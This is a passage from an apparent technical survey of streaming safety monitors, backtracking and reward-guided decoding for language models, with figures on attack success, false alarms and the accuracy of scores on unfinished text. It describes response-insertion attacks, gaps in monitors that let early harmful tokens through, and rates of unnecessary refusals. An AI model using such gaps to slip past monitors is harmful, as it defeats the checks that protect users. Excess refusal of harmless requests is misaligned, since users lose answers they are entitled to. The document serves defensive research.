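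The results were the best of any rewriting method described here. Harmful requests from real chatbot users succeeded 1 to 2 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 28 percent for standard models and 14 to 17 percent for models trained only on the new examples. When attackers inserted harmful text partway through the response, their success rate fell from 68–81 percent to 3–7 percent. Models trained only on the examples resisted these insertions equally well, so the practice stage mainly helped with direct requests. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

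Sel and colleagues also measured how much of this depends on going back. Blocking the backtracking tokens in the trained model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1 to 18 percent, and blocking backtracking only in the middle of a response raised it to 7 percent. With a critic that was right 82 percent of the time instead of about 98 percent, attacks still succeeded only 2 to 4 percent of the time.

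Short corrections also reduce the delay for the user. If the model deletes only the last few dozen tokens, the service can hold back just those instead of the whole response. At about 25 tokens per second, a 50-token buffer delays the text by 2 seconds. However, any harmful passage longer than the buffer will start to appear before the model can delete it.

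## The case for stopping the response from outside

The most effective backtracking methods retrain the base model, and the other methods need control over its decoding. A streaming monitor can work without either retraining or control over decoding. It is a separate classifier that receives the prompt and each new token, updates its running score, and ends the response when the score crosses a threshold. After "People from that town are", the base model would draw the next word as usual. If it drew "disgusting", the safety value would fall from 0.72 to 0.10, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would end the response.

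The monitor leaves the base model's output unchanged unless it stops the response, whereas value-filtered decoding changed many responses that were already harmless. Monitoring is also easier than rewriting, because a monitor only has to recognise harm, not produce a good alternative.

An operator can update the monitor without changing the base model. Retraining a small classifier for a new kind of harm costs far less than retraining the base model, and it cannot make the base model's ordinary answers worse, whereas BSAFE's training data did. Li and colleagues point out that this works even for a company that builds its application on another firm's model and cannot change that model. The operator can also choose separately what happens after a stop, such as a standard refusal, a new attempt or an answer from a different model.

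The drawback of a monitor is that a false alarm deprives the user of the rest of the answer, whereas a token filter that rejects a harmless word only changes the sentence slightly. A monitor is therefore useful only if it rarely flags harmless text, even though it checks the text hundreds of times per response.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

Some services already check text during generation, but their detectors were trained on complete responses. Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor to close this gap. They needed examples with a label on every token, so they created FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses. Some responses came from an existing safety dataset. The researchers generated others with a version of Llama 3.1 modified to answer harmful requests, and used a vote among three moderation tools, including Perspective, to label each of these as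 harmful or not.

To label the tokens, a language model first marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a grammar tool then marked the content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and left function words such as "the" and "of" as harmless. For example, one response in the dataset explains how to break into an email account. In its sentence "Find the victim's email address", the words "find", "victim", "email" and "address" all count as harmful. The labels therefore show roughly where the harm is, but not which words cause it.

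The monitor is a Qwen2.5 language model with two small scorers in place of its usual output. The token scorer estimates the probability of harm at each token, and the response scorer judges the whole response from the model's internal activity at the last token. Training minimises

L = α·L_token + (1 − α)·L_response + β·L_logic,

where the first two terms measure each scorer's errors, and α and β set the weights. The third term penalises contradictions between the scorers:

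L_logic = −log(1 − r + r·m),

where r is the estimated probability that the response is harmful and m is the highest token score in it. If r is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. The term has almost no effect in the opposite case, where a token scores 0.9 in a response that looks harmless (r = 0.1), because the penalty is then only 0.01. It mainly teaches the monitor not to overlook harmful responses. Without it, the share of harmful responses that the largest monitor caught fell from 97 to 92 percent.

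Both scorers share one network, so learning to judge whole responses also helps the network recognise openings that tend to lead to harm. The researchers remove the response scorer after training. During generation, the monitor ends the response at the k-th token whose score reaches a set level.

The next table compares the monitor with ordinary detectors of the same size, also trained on FineHarm. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the detector flags. F1 combines the two into a single score out of 100. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

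| Detector | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response detector, complete responses | 95.74 | 98.19 | 92.75 |
| Whole-response detector, prefixes | 88.77 | 87.79 | 78.60 |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 95.64 | 97.91 | 97.45 |

When run on unfinished responses, the 7-billion-parameter detector still caught 98 percent of harmful responses, but it also flagged 37 percent of harmless ones, compared with 2 percent for the Streaming Content Monitor. A detector that runs at every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm, and the 7-billion-parameter detector had never learned to recognize harmless unfinished text.

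The comparison at 7 billion parameters probably exaggerates the monitor's advantage. The researchers tuned k up to 10 and the score level up to 0.9, and the ordinary detector ended up at both maximums, so stricter settings might have reduced its false alarms. This detector was also less accurate on complete responses than the one with 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that its training went poorly. At the two smaller sizes, the monitor was almost as accurate as a detector that sees the whole response.

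The test and training responses also came from the same dataset. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter monitor on three other datasets, where its F1 score for harmful responses averaged only 74.5.

On FineHarm, the monitor needed an average of 18 percent of a harmful response to detect it, or roughly 75 words of a response of average length (about 416 words). It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10 percent of their tokens, and over 80 percent within the first 30 percent. Words such as "However" seem to help the monitor, because they often mark the point where a response turns from a warning to instructions.

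A higher k makes the monitor less likely to stop a response. As k increased, precision rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while recall fell from about 99 to 91 percent. The main results used k = 4.

The count never goes down, so the monitor is more likely to stop a harmless response by mistake the longer it runs. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags each harmless token with an independent probability of 0.1 percent. With k = 4, it would stop 0.2 percent of harmless responses with 500 tokens, but 57 percent of those with 4,000 tokens.

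### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard stops a response when it flags two tokens in a row, so its false stops depend less on the response's length. With the same invented error rate, it would wrongly stop only about 0.4 percent of harmless 4,000-token responses. Real errors are likely to cluster, which would raise that figure.

This rule suits the way the Qwen Team labelled Qwen3Guard's training data. The team found the token at which a response became unsafe and labelled it and all later tokens unsafe, so an accurate classifier should keep flagging tokens once harm has begun. In FineHarm, by contrast, the label switches back to harmless at the next function word.

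The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a streaming system that adds two classifiers to a Qwen3 language model. One rates the prompt before the response begins, so the service can refuse immediately, and the other rates each token of the response. The streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete responses. On English responses, the largest streaming model reached an average F1 score of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the largest model that reads complete responses.

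To measure the delay, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The monitor's first flag fell in that sentence in 86 percent of them. Detection was slower for responses that included reasoning, the working notes that some models write before they answer. The monitor detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67 percent of 569 such cases.

The streaming version also avoids repeated work. If an operator ran the whole-response version after every 32 new tokens, it would have to reprocess the response from the start each time. For a response of 1,024 tokens, it would process 16,896 tokens in total, compared with 1,024 for the streaming version.

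### Reusing the base model's computations

Qwen3Guard still needs a second language model to read everything the first one writes. Kelp, also from Alibaba, avoids this by reading the internal activity that the base model has already computed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, describe it as a classifier with 20 million parameters and a memory, which it updates at each token:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate.

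The candidate combines the new token with the old memory, and z is a number between 0 and 1 that the classifier learns to compute. The memory is a list of numbers, but one number is enough to show the effect. If the old memory is 0.2 and the candidate is 0.9, the new memory is 0.27 with z = 0.1 and 0.76 with z = 0.8. The classifier therefore accumulates weak evidence slowly but responds at once to a clear sign of harm.

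Kelp needs labels only for whole responses. Its training assumes that a response starts out harmless and, if it turns harmful, stays harmful. The target for the first ten tokens is always "harmless", and the target for the last ten is the label of the whole response. For the tokens in between, training penalises scores that jump around or fall.

These assumptions raised the classifier's F1 score from 50.9 to 83.3 when any token could trigger a stop. When the researchers used only the score at the last token, F1 barely changed, from 84.3 to 84.6. A classifier that judges finished text well can therefore still perform poorly when it monitors text as it is generated.

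Kelp added about 0.4 seconds to the 22.7 seconds that the base model took to write 1,024 tokens. In a separate test, it reduced the share of harmful responses from 16.5 to 2.0 percent, while a general helpfulness score fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. The monitor is less independent, however, because it works only if the operator can read the base model's internal activity, and each new base model needs its own version. Training data written by other models worked almost as well as the base model's own responses, so the operator doesn't have to collect new data for each one.

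NExT-Guard gets by without token labels in another way. Fang and colleagues started from the version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete responses, and argued that its internal activity must already register harm as it reads. They extracted this information with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation in each of a set of safe and unsafe examples, and computed

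s = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / (unsafe standard deviation + safe standard deviation).

A feature gets a high s if it is consistently more active in unsafe text. NExT-Guard keeps the best features, typically 32, multiplies each one's activation at the current token by its s, and adds up the results. It stops the response when the sum crosses a threshold.

NExT-Guard's F1 score averaged 84.3 on three datasets of responses, compared with 77.0 for the next-best streaming monitor, a version of Qwen3Guard. The lead comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard 63.7. On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scored lower, 81.2 to Qwen3Guard's 84.6, and on the third dataset the two were nearly equal.

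Fang and colleagues also compared when the monitors stop a response. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. NExT-Guard usually stopped near that token, while Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor often stopped earlier. The researchers attribute the early stops to overreaction to single keywords. But a monitor that forecasts harm should stop before the harm appears. An early stop is a mistake only if the response would have stayed harmless, and all 300 responses turned unsafe, so this test could not show whether the monitors make that mistake.

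*PGuard* (2026), another Alibaba design, moves the classifier into the serving engine, the software that runs a language model for many users at once. This matters because a badly timed request for a score can delay every response in the same batch for far longer than the score takes to compute. PGuard combines the internal activity of several layers of the base model and returns its scores alongside the generated tokens. One version scores each token separately, and two others carry a memory from token to token. To save time, PGuard can update that memory at every token but compute a score only at regular intervals.

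PGuard increased total response time by 0.82 to 2.26 percent on a base model with 122 billion parameters. Its F1 score for recognising harmful requests in text prompts averaged 83.6 with a smaller base model, close to Qwen3Guard's. That score does not measure how well it recognises harmful responses. An operator can also have PGuard screen all traffic and send only the flagged cases to a larger external guard model.

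### Whole sentences and a second check

A single token often provides too little context for a reliable judgment. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore run their monitor only at the end of each sentence. They trained it on complete responses and on responses cut off after a sentence, often near the first unsafe one. On one dataset, adding the cut-off responses to the training data raised the share of unsafe responses caught within two sentences from 61 to 89 percent.

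Averaged over five datasets, SentGuard caught 90.5 percent of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and raised false alarms on 7.41 percent of safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without training for the task, caught about 66 percent, with false alarms on 18 percent. Because the count begins at the start of the response rather than the start of the harm, a system can get credit for predicting harm before it appears. But this also makes detection look fast on datasets where most unsafe responses are harmful from the beginning.

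*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing context by predicting what comes next. The paper gives the example of a monitor that stops a response at "how to overdose", although the text is about preventing overdoses. When a small version of Qwen3Guard flags the text, FreoStream runs a second check instead of stopping the response. A copy of the same model with extra training summarises how the response will probably continue, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. FreoStream stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

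The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. The second check reduced unnecessary refusals from 28.7 to 7.2 percent. Requiring two verdicts can only make a monitor miss more harm, but the success rate of attacks rose only from 12.0 to 12.5 percent. With DeepSeek-R1 as the base model, unnecessary refusals fell from 20.9 to 9.4 percent, and attacks succeeded about as often as before.

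### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with monitors of this kind, called Constitutional Classifiers, which it first described in a 2025 paper of that name. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may and may not provide, for example about chemical weapons. Language models use the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and the classifiers learn from these. To change the policy, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

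The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. At every token, the response classifier predicted whether the complete response would be harmful. It was trained at each token to match the label for the complete text, so it needed no labels for individual tokens. A neutral opening such as "Here is some background" occurs in both harmful and harmless examples, so the classifier learned to give it an intermediate score. The system increased the computation needed for generation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

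The second version, which Anthropic presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges the prompt and the response together, as the crowdworkers for BeaverTails did. Running a large classifier on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so a lighter classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the large one. The lighter classifier can raise many false alarms without bothering users, because the exchanges it flags are checked again rather than refused immediately.

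This system needs 40 times less computation than running the large classifier on everything. As a hypothetical example, if screening all the traffic takes 1 percent of that computation and 1.5 percent of the traffic is passed on to the large classifier, the total is 2.5 percent, or one fortieth.

The new system refuses only 0.05 percent of real traffic, or 500 in a million requests. At SentGuard's false alarm rate of 7.41 percent, a monitor would wrongly flag about 74,000 in a million safe responses. The two figures are not directly comparable, because SentGuard's test data contain far more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does. Anthropic's rules also cover a narrow range of severe harms, and few ordinary conversations come close to them. Doubtful cases would be much more common for a monitor that looks for insults or hate speech. Still, Anthropic's result shows that a streaming monitor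 can protect a large public service without noticeably disturbing most of its users.

### Text the user has already seen

When a monitor stops a response, the text already on the user's screen stays there unless the service replaces it with a refusal. Replacing it prevents the user from copying it later, but the user may already have read it. In a voice conversation, the service cannot take back what the user has already heard.

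Test results can hide this problem. In the test where Kelp reduced harmful responses to 2.0 percent, the researchers replaced every flagged response with a refusal before counting the harmful ones. A user reading the text as it was generated would have seen the beginning of some of those flagged responses.

The alternative is a buffer, which holds back the newest text until the monitor has checked it. If the monitor stops the response d tokens after the harm begins and the buffer holds b tokens, the user sees d − b harmful tokens, or none if b is at least d. For example, a 10-token buffer would let 5 harmful tokens through if detection took 15. Detection is slow in reasoning text, so the buffer there would have to be very long. At 25 tokens per second, a 128-token buffer would delay the text by about 5 seconds and still be too short for a third of the cases in Qwen3Guard's test.

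SentGuard's buffer holds one sentence at a time. The base model writes the next sentence while the monitor checks the finished one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. In a simulation with responses of 16 short sentences, each check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the base model for every check would add 576 milliseconds per response. Running the checks in parallel added 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finished before the next sentence did. The user must also wait for the first complete sentence, which takes about half a second at 20 tokens per second.

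FreoStream's second check also runs while the base model writes, and it can generate up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Without a buffer, the user could keep reading a harmful passage after the first flag until the second check finishes.

A buffer also lets the service rewrite a passage before anyone sees it. The Qwen Team tested this with CARE, a system that deletes the unsafe passage and has the base model try again, up to five times. With Qwen3Guard as the monitor and a buffer of 40 tokens, the share of safe responses to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent. A judge also rated the responses better overall, with an average score of 66.4 instead of 50.0. Rewriting added an average wait of about 70 tokens, or roughly 3 seconds at 25 tokens per second.

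## Whether a score on unfinished text can be trusted

Every method that acts before a response is complete needs the score of a prefix to predict how the response will end, whereas choosing among complete responses requires only a score for finished text. A scorer that is accurate on finished text can still fail at this prediction. For example, one whole-response detector wrongly flagged 37 percent of harmless responses when it ran on prefixes.

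### Toxicity and length

A good early score would mean little if responses became steadily more toxic as they grew. Longer responses are more likely to contain a toxic sentence, but this can be true even if later sentences are no more likely to be toxic than earlier ones. For example, if each sentence independently has a 1 percent chance of being toxic, a response of 10 sentences has about a 10 percent chance of containing a toxic one, and a response of 50 sentences has about a 40 percent chance.

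The harmful responses that Li and colleagues collected don't show a steady slide either, since the harmful words in them were spread fairly evenly.

Two studies recorded the length of toxic responses, but neither was designed to test whether a score on unfinished text can be trusted. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-4 to respond in approximately a given number of words. It used 10 prompts that had drawn toxic responses before, 10 random ones, and 20 that asked for an insult in some literary form, such as alliteration. It reports that toxicity varied with length, task and language. *TRUSTGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) told eight models to say something toxic about everyday social situations, left out the refusals, and scored the rest with Perspective.

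Neither study follows a single text as it grows. A 20-word insult can be almost entirely abuse, while a 500-word one needs a setting, characters or a plot, which can dilute the abuse. A lower score for the longer text would therefore not show that a response improves as the model writes it.

The models are also old, and the prompts ask for abuse outright. Such tests can show how Perspective scores short and long insults, but not how often a current model produces abuse that nobody requested. The request made a large difference in the study of ChatGPT. The insult prompts had an average toxicity of 0.478, compared with 0.027 for 52,002 responses to ordinary instructions. Only 13 of those responses scored above 0.5.

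### Why an ideal score has no average drift

An exact safety value stays the same on average as a text grows, even if the text's toxicity changes. By the averaging rule, the value of "People from that town are" (0.72) is the weighted mean of the values after the three possible next tokens (0.98, 0.70 and 0.10). Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected amount after the next round equals the amount now.

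The property holds because V already accounts for everything the prefix indicates about the rest of the response. If a base model tends to produce abuse late in long responses, V is lower from the start rather than sinking over the course of a typical response. A drop in V therefore reflects what the model has drawn in this particular response. When the base model draws "disgusting" and V drops from 0.72 to 0.10, that word caused the drop, so the system needs no correction for length.

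With the same numbers, if a harmless ending counts as 1 and a harmful one as 0, the variance of the outcome before the next token is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202. After that token, the variance is V(1 − V), which averages 0.091 over the three possible tokens. The next token therefore removes, on average, 55 percent of the uncertainty about the ending.

A chart of harmful responses alone would still show a decline. In the example, the next token lowers the average value from 0.72 to 0.32 among responses that end up harmful and raises it to 0.87 among those that end up harmless. Sorting responses by how they end creates both trends, which cancel in the average over all responses.

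Exact values would also solve the problem that each repeated check gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose a system stops a response as soon as the forecast chance of harm, 1 − V, reaches 0.9. At least 90 percent of the stopped responses would have ended up harmful, however many checks the system made. If the chance of harm is 0.28 at the start, the system can stop at most 0.28 / 0.9, or 31 percent, of all responses, because otherwise more than 28 percent of all responses would have ended up harmful. At most a tenth of the stopped responses are false alarms, so false alarms affect at most about 3 percent of all responses.

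Real scorers only approximate V, but the martingale property can be used to test them. The operator lets the base model write many responses without intervention and averages the scores at each position, using the final verdict for responses that have already finished. If the average falls from 0.80 after ten tokens to 0.70 at the end, the early scores were too high by 0.10 on average. A scorer can pass this test and still be useless, since one that gives every prefix 0.72 shows no drift but can't warn that a response is becoming harmful.

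### What training on complete responses leaves open

Methods such as ARGS use a reward model trained only on complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) that such a model may give an unfinished response any score at all.

The proof treats the score of a response as the sum of contributions from its tokens:

r(response) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

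Training compares complete responses, so it determines only their total scores. If a three-token response has a total of 3, its tokens could contribute 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or −5, 4 and 4. All three fit the training data equally well, but the score after two tokens would be 2, 0 or −1, respectively.

The error can reverse a ranking. Suppose two reward models both give a harmless response a final score of 2 and a harmful one a final score of −1. The first model scores the first halves of these responses 1 and −1, while the second scores them −4 and 5. Both models predict that 95 percent of people will prefer the harmless response, so their training loss on this pair is the same. But a system that uses the second model to guide generation will favour the harmful opening.

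Rashid and colleagues also describe a scoring model in which every token contributes zero except the last. Before the last token, all candidates get the same score, which cancels in the exponential formula, so the base model writes everything but the final token without steering.

The theorem concerns what the training data fail to determine, and it does not show that real reward models behave this badly. A network that has learned to recognise a threat in complete responses will probably recognise one in a prefix too, and a prefix that ends with a full stop often looks like a short complete response. Finding out how large the errors are in practice requires measuring them.

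### Training on prefixes

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a pair after i tokens and assume that people who prefer one response also prefer its opening. The loss has the same form as for complete responses:

loss = −log σ(r(first i tokens of the winner) − r(first i tokens of the loser)).

With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response with the first opening beats a response with the second, so the score is a forecast of the finished response. PARGS, which uses this reward model, was one of the token-level methods that did worse than best-of-20 selection in the tests by Chittepu and colleagues.

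On summaries of Reddit posts, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS. PARGS reached 2.06 when it always took the highest-scoring token, so part of the gain came from drawing tokens at random. On conversations from HH-RLHF, which include harmful requests, PARGS averaged −0.88 and ARGS −0.97. The standard errors were about 0.19, so there was no clear benefit. Choosing the best of ten complete responses to the same conversations reached 0.17.

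A year later, several of the same researchers proved that this remedy can also rank prefixes wrongly. The proof in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs only four responses and three comparisons. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the training data contain these judgements:

- A tactful critique that begins with "Honestly" beats a bland reply that begins with "Nice".
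- The bland reply beats a sneer that begins with "Honestly".
- The bland reply also beats an insult that begins with "Honestly".

"Honestly" wins one comparison out of three, so training sets σ(r("Honestly") − r("Nice")) to 1/3. "Honestly" therefore scores 0.69 points below "Nice", although the best of the four responses begins with "Honestly".

A second theorem in the 2025 paper applies to Controlled Decoding, whose scorer predicts the average reward of the base model's continuations. Suppose the base model continues "Honestly" with the critique (reward 6) half the time and the insult (reward −6) half the time, and always continues "Nice" with the bland reply (reward 4). "Honestly" then has a value of 0 and "Nice" a value of 4, so the system again steers away from the best response.

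Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix score should not depend on the base model. They propose scoring each prefix by its best possible continuation:

V(prefix) = highest V(prefix + token) over all next tokens.

"Honestly" would then have a value of 6. The reward model, FaRMA, learns this rule and scores every possible next token in one run. This cut the average time per summary from 19.4 to 3.0 seconds.

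For safety, the average score across continuations is often a better guide than the best score. If the base model writes the rest alone, "Honestly" leads to an insult half the time, so a cautious operator has good reason to choose "Nice". Scoring by the best continuation hides that risk. It would give almost every prefix a perfect score for harmlessness, since even "People from that town are disgusting" has a harmless continuation. This rule suits a system that can reliably find the best continuation. The systems described here improve on the base model but still make mistakes, so the forecast should fall between the average and the best.

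The example with three comparisons is more troubling for safety because the score depends on the mix of examples in the dataset. If the data contain two insults for every critique, "Honestly" gets a low score even if only one in a hundred of the base model's continuations is an insult. Training on the base model's own continuations avoids this error, but each new base model then needs new training data.

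### Early scores compared with final ones

An ordinary reward model's scores can fluctuate widely within a response. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tracked the score of an answer about statistics sentence by sentence. The score dropped by 6.13 points at a sentence that announced a formula and ended with a colon, then rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the answer began to explain the symbols.

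A drop of 6.13 points on the reward model's scale predicts that 99.8 percent of people would prefer the answer to end one sentence earlier. That is reasonable if the text is finished, since people don't want an answer that stops at a colon. But the score is useless for predicting the quality of the full answer, because the formula was about to follow.

Qiu and colleagues also compared the scores of different responses to a single prompt, one third of the way through, with their final scores and found "barely any correlation". Cutting the text where CARDS would end a segment helped only slightly. One prompt is little evidence, but a larger test of their system, TreeBoN, was consistent with this. TreeBoN writes many openings, discards those with low scores and branches out from the rest. When an ordinary reward model guided the search, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's responses of up to 192 tokens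 to those from best-of-128 selection only 51 percent of the time. The figure rose to 64 percent with a score computed token by token from two language models, one trained on human preferences. At 768 tokens, this advantage had disappeared.

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their method starts with many responses and abandons the lowest-scoring ones whenever the computer's memory is nearly full. In their main example, a user asks how to hack into a bank account and steal money. Llama 3 8B wrote 1,000 responses, and a reward model scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. One response that began with a refusal scored 2.92 early and 8.19 at the end, the highest final score. Another, which began to explain how hackers proceed, scored −1.88 early and −0.50 at the end.

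Abandoning every response with an early score below 2.92 would have saved about 85 percent of the tokens without losing the best response. But that cut-off is the early score of the response that turned out best, so nobody could have known it in advance. Early and final scores also correlated positively on 100 other prompts.

The two results are compatible. The test with one prompt scored prefixes of at most 64 tokens, whereas speculative rejection waited for 256. Responses to a request for help with theft also split early into refusals and instructions, which a reward model can easily tell apart. Responses to a harmless question may differ mainly in details that come later.

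Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, measured how the correlation between a partial response's score and its final score changes with length. They used 50 prompts from HH-RLHF and responses of up to 128 tokens, divided into blocks of 32. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

Much of this rise is automatic, because the final text contains the prefix. Suppose each of four blocks added an independent amount to the score, with the same variance. The score after the first block would have a correlation of √(1/4) = 0.50 with the final score, even though it contained no information about the other three blocks. After the third block, the correlation would be √(3/4) = 0.87. The measured 0.51 is therefore no evidence that the first block predicts the rest. The measured 0.97 after the third block shows that the last block changed the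 score little, but by then three quarters of the longest responses had been written.

Early scores were still useful. Quamar and colleagues generated several candidates for each block and kept the highest-scoring one. They compared three ways of dividing 120 candidates among four blocks. With Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, GPT-4.1 preferred the results to the base model's own responses 81 percent of the time when most candidates were generated at the start (64, 32, 16 and 8), 76 percent with 30 for each block, and 73 percent with most at the end. The figures for a version of Llama with preference training were 74, 71 and 75 percent, in the same order, and did not follow this pattern.

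A rough score is enough for choosing among 64 openings, because the user gets an answer whichever one is chosen. Stopping a response requires a more accurate score, because the user loses the rest of the answer if it is stopped by mistake.

### Training for consistency

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SP-PRM, the most direct attempt to make early and final scores agree. In the paper, a reward model is consistent if, whenever one response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. With a perfectly consistent model, always picking the highest-scoring token would produce the highest-scoring response.

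Strict consistency is too strong a requirement, however. In the poem example, the critique beats the bland reply, so "Honestly" must score at least as high as "Nice". The bland reply beats the insult, so "Nice" must also score at least as high as "Honestly". The two openings must therefore have equal scores, and so must any openings whose possible endings overlap in quality. A perfectly consistent score could not show that one such opening leads to insults more often than another.

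SP-PRM aims to rank prefixes in the same order as the full responses only where that seems reasonable. Xie and colleagues cut pairs of responses at random points and train on the prefixes, much as PARGS does, but they discard a pair if a larger reward model scores the losing response's prefix higher. They also give more weight to pairs about which the larger model is confident. Without this check, the scrambled egg recipe in their example degenerated into repeated words such as "stir stir stir".

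The next table compares these findings with a small test in which Rashid and colleagues asked two people to choose the more promising of two unfinished summaries. The table shows how often the prefix scores put two responses in the right order; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The percentages for the test by Quamar and colleagues come from Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, which rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

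| Test | What counts as the right order | Length of prefix | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues | Human choice between the same prefixes | 25%, 50%, 75% of the summary | 50%, 43%, 50% |
| Quamar and colleagues | Final scores from the same reward model | 32 and 96 tokens | 71%, 92% |
| Xie and colleagues, before training | Human choice between complete responses | 5 and 50 tokens | 57%, 60% |
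| Xie and colleagues, after training | Human choice between complete responses | 5 and 50 tokens | over 55%, up to 65% |

The first row is based on only about ten pairs of summaries per length. On complete summaries, the reward model agreed with the two people 80 percent of the time. The second row looks best partly because it compares a reward model with itself, so a model that made the same error on the prefix and the complete response would still count as right.

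The last two rows, which come closest to what a safety system needs, show a modest gain. Even when it saw complete responses, the reward model that Mudgal and colleagues used picked the preferred one in only 71 percent of pairs, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target. The effect on safety was also modest. On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests on which CARDS had made little difference, SP-PRM lowered the attack success rate by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the base model and search method.

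Stronger judges did no better with five tokens. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human judges, chose between prefixes of that length, their choices matched the preference between the complete responses less than 45 percent of the time. After 50 tokens, agreement was still below 65 percent. This suggests that part of the problem is the text itself, since the first five tokens may not contain enough information to determine which response will be better, and more training cannot supply what is missing.

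### How to find the earliest usable score

Most of these measurements concern general preference, which combines helpfulness with harmlessness. They also do not distinguish errors caused by a weak scorer from errors caused by an opening that reveals too little about the rest of the text. An experiment could separate the two by measuring the safety value itself.

Researchers would take 200 prompts, a mix of ordinary, borderline and harmful requests, and have a current base model write 10 responses to each. They would cut every response after 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tokens and have the base model continue each prefix 64 times, for a total of up to 768,000 continuations. A judge unrelated to the scorer would label the endings, and people would check a sample of the labels. The share of harmless endings estimates V for each prefix, with a standard error of at most about 0.06.

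Two numbers at each length would then answer the question. The first is the share of the uncertainty about the ending that an exact value would settle, calculated as in the example where one token settled 55 percent. This is a ceiling for every possible scorer. The second is the share that the actual scorer settles:

1 − (average squared error of the scores) / (average variance of the outcome given only the prompt).

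If the ceiling after 20 tokens is 10 percent, operators should wait for more text. If the ceiling is 60 percent and the scorer reaches 15 percent, a better scorer could act after 20 tokens.

Researchers have to compare responses to the same prompt, because a scorer can otherwise seem to predict harm well just by recognising dangerous requests, which a check on the prompt could do before the response begins. They should also report results separately for prefixes that are still harmless, since detecting harm already in the text requires no prediction.

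Ant Group's test of SingProbe, which continued openings that were still safe, comes closest to this design. It is good evidence that a score can predict harm before any appears. But the test did not vary the length of the openings systematically, so we can't tell from it how many tokens a scorer needs.

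## Where the threshold should be set, and by whom

A filter, rewriting system or monitor needs a threshold at which to act. If it intervenes when the safety value V falls below a threshold c, raising c catches more harmful responses but also interferes with more harmless ones. Only a perfect scorer would avoid this trade-off, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many harmless responses to interfere with for each harmful one prevented.

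### The 0.5 convention

Toxicity researchers have mostly set the threshold by habit. RealToxicityPrompts set it at a Perspective API score of 0.5, and studies that use the test have kept that number. Other studies use 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that researchers often don't report their threshold. Published guidance on thresholds existed, but only for particular tasks and collections of text.

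Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that were half toxic, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a text is more likely toxic than not. Suppose the scores were exact probabilities for such data, and an operator applied them to a stream in which 2 percent of texts are toxic. By Bayes' rule, the odds of toxicity would be 49 times lower than the score implies. A text that scores 0.5 would have a 2 percent chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.7 about 4.5 percent. A text would have to score 0.98 to be as likely toxic as not.

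The same score also indicated different levels of toxicity in different texts. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97, so a threshold of 0.5 blocked only the English word. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 words, so the rest of a long response had no effect on the score. Its published documentation did not mention this limit.

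The threshold's meaning also changed over time, as Jigsaw retrained the model without providing version numbers or a list of changes. A later version labelled 49 percent fewer of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts as toxic and changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

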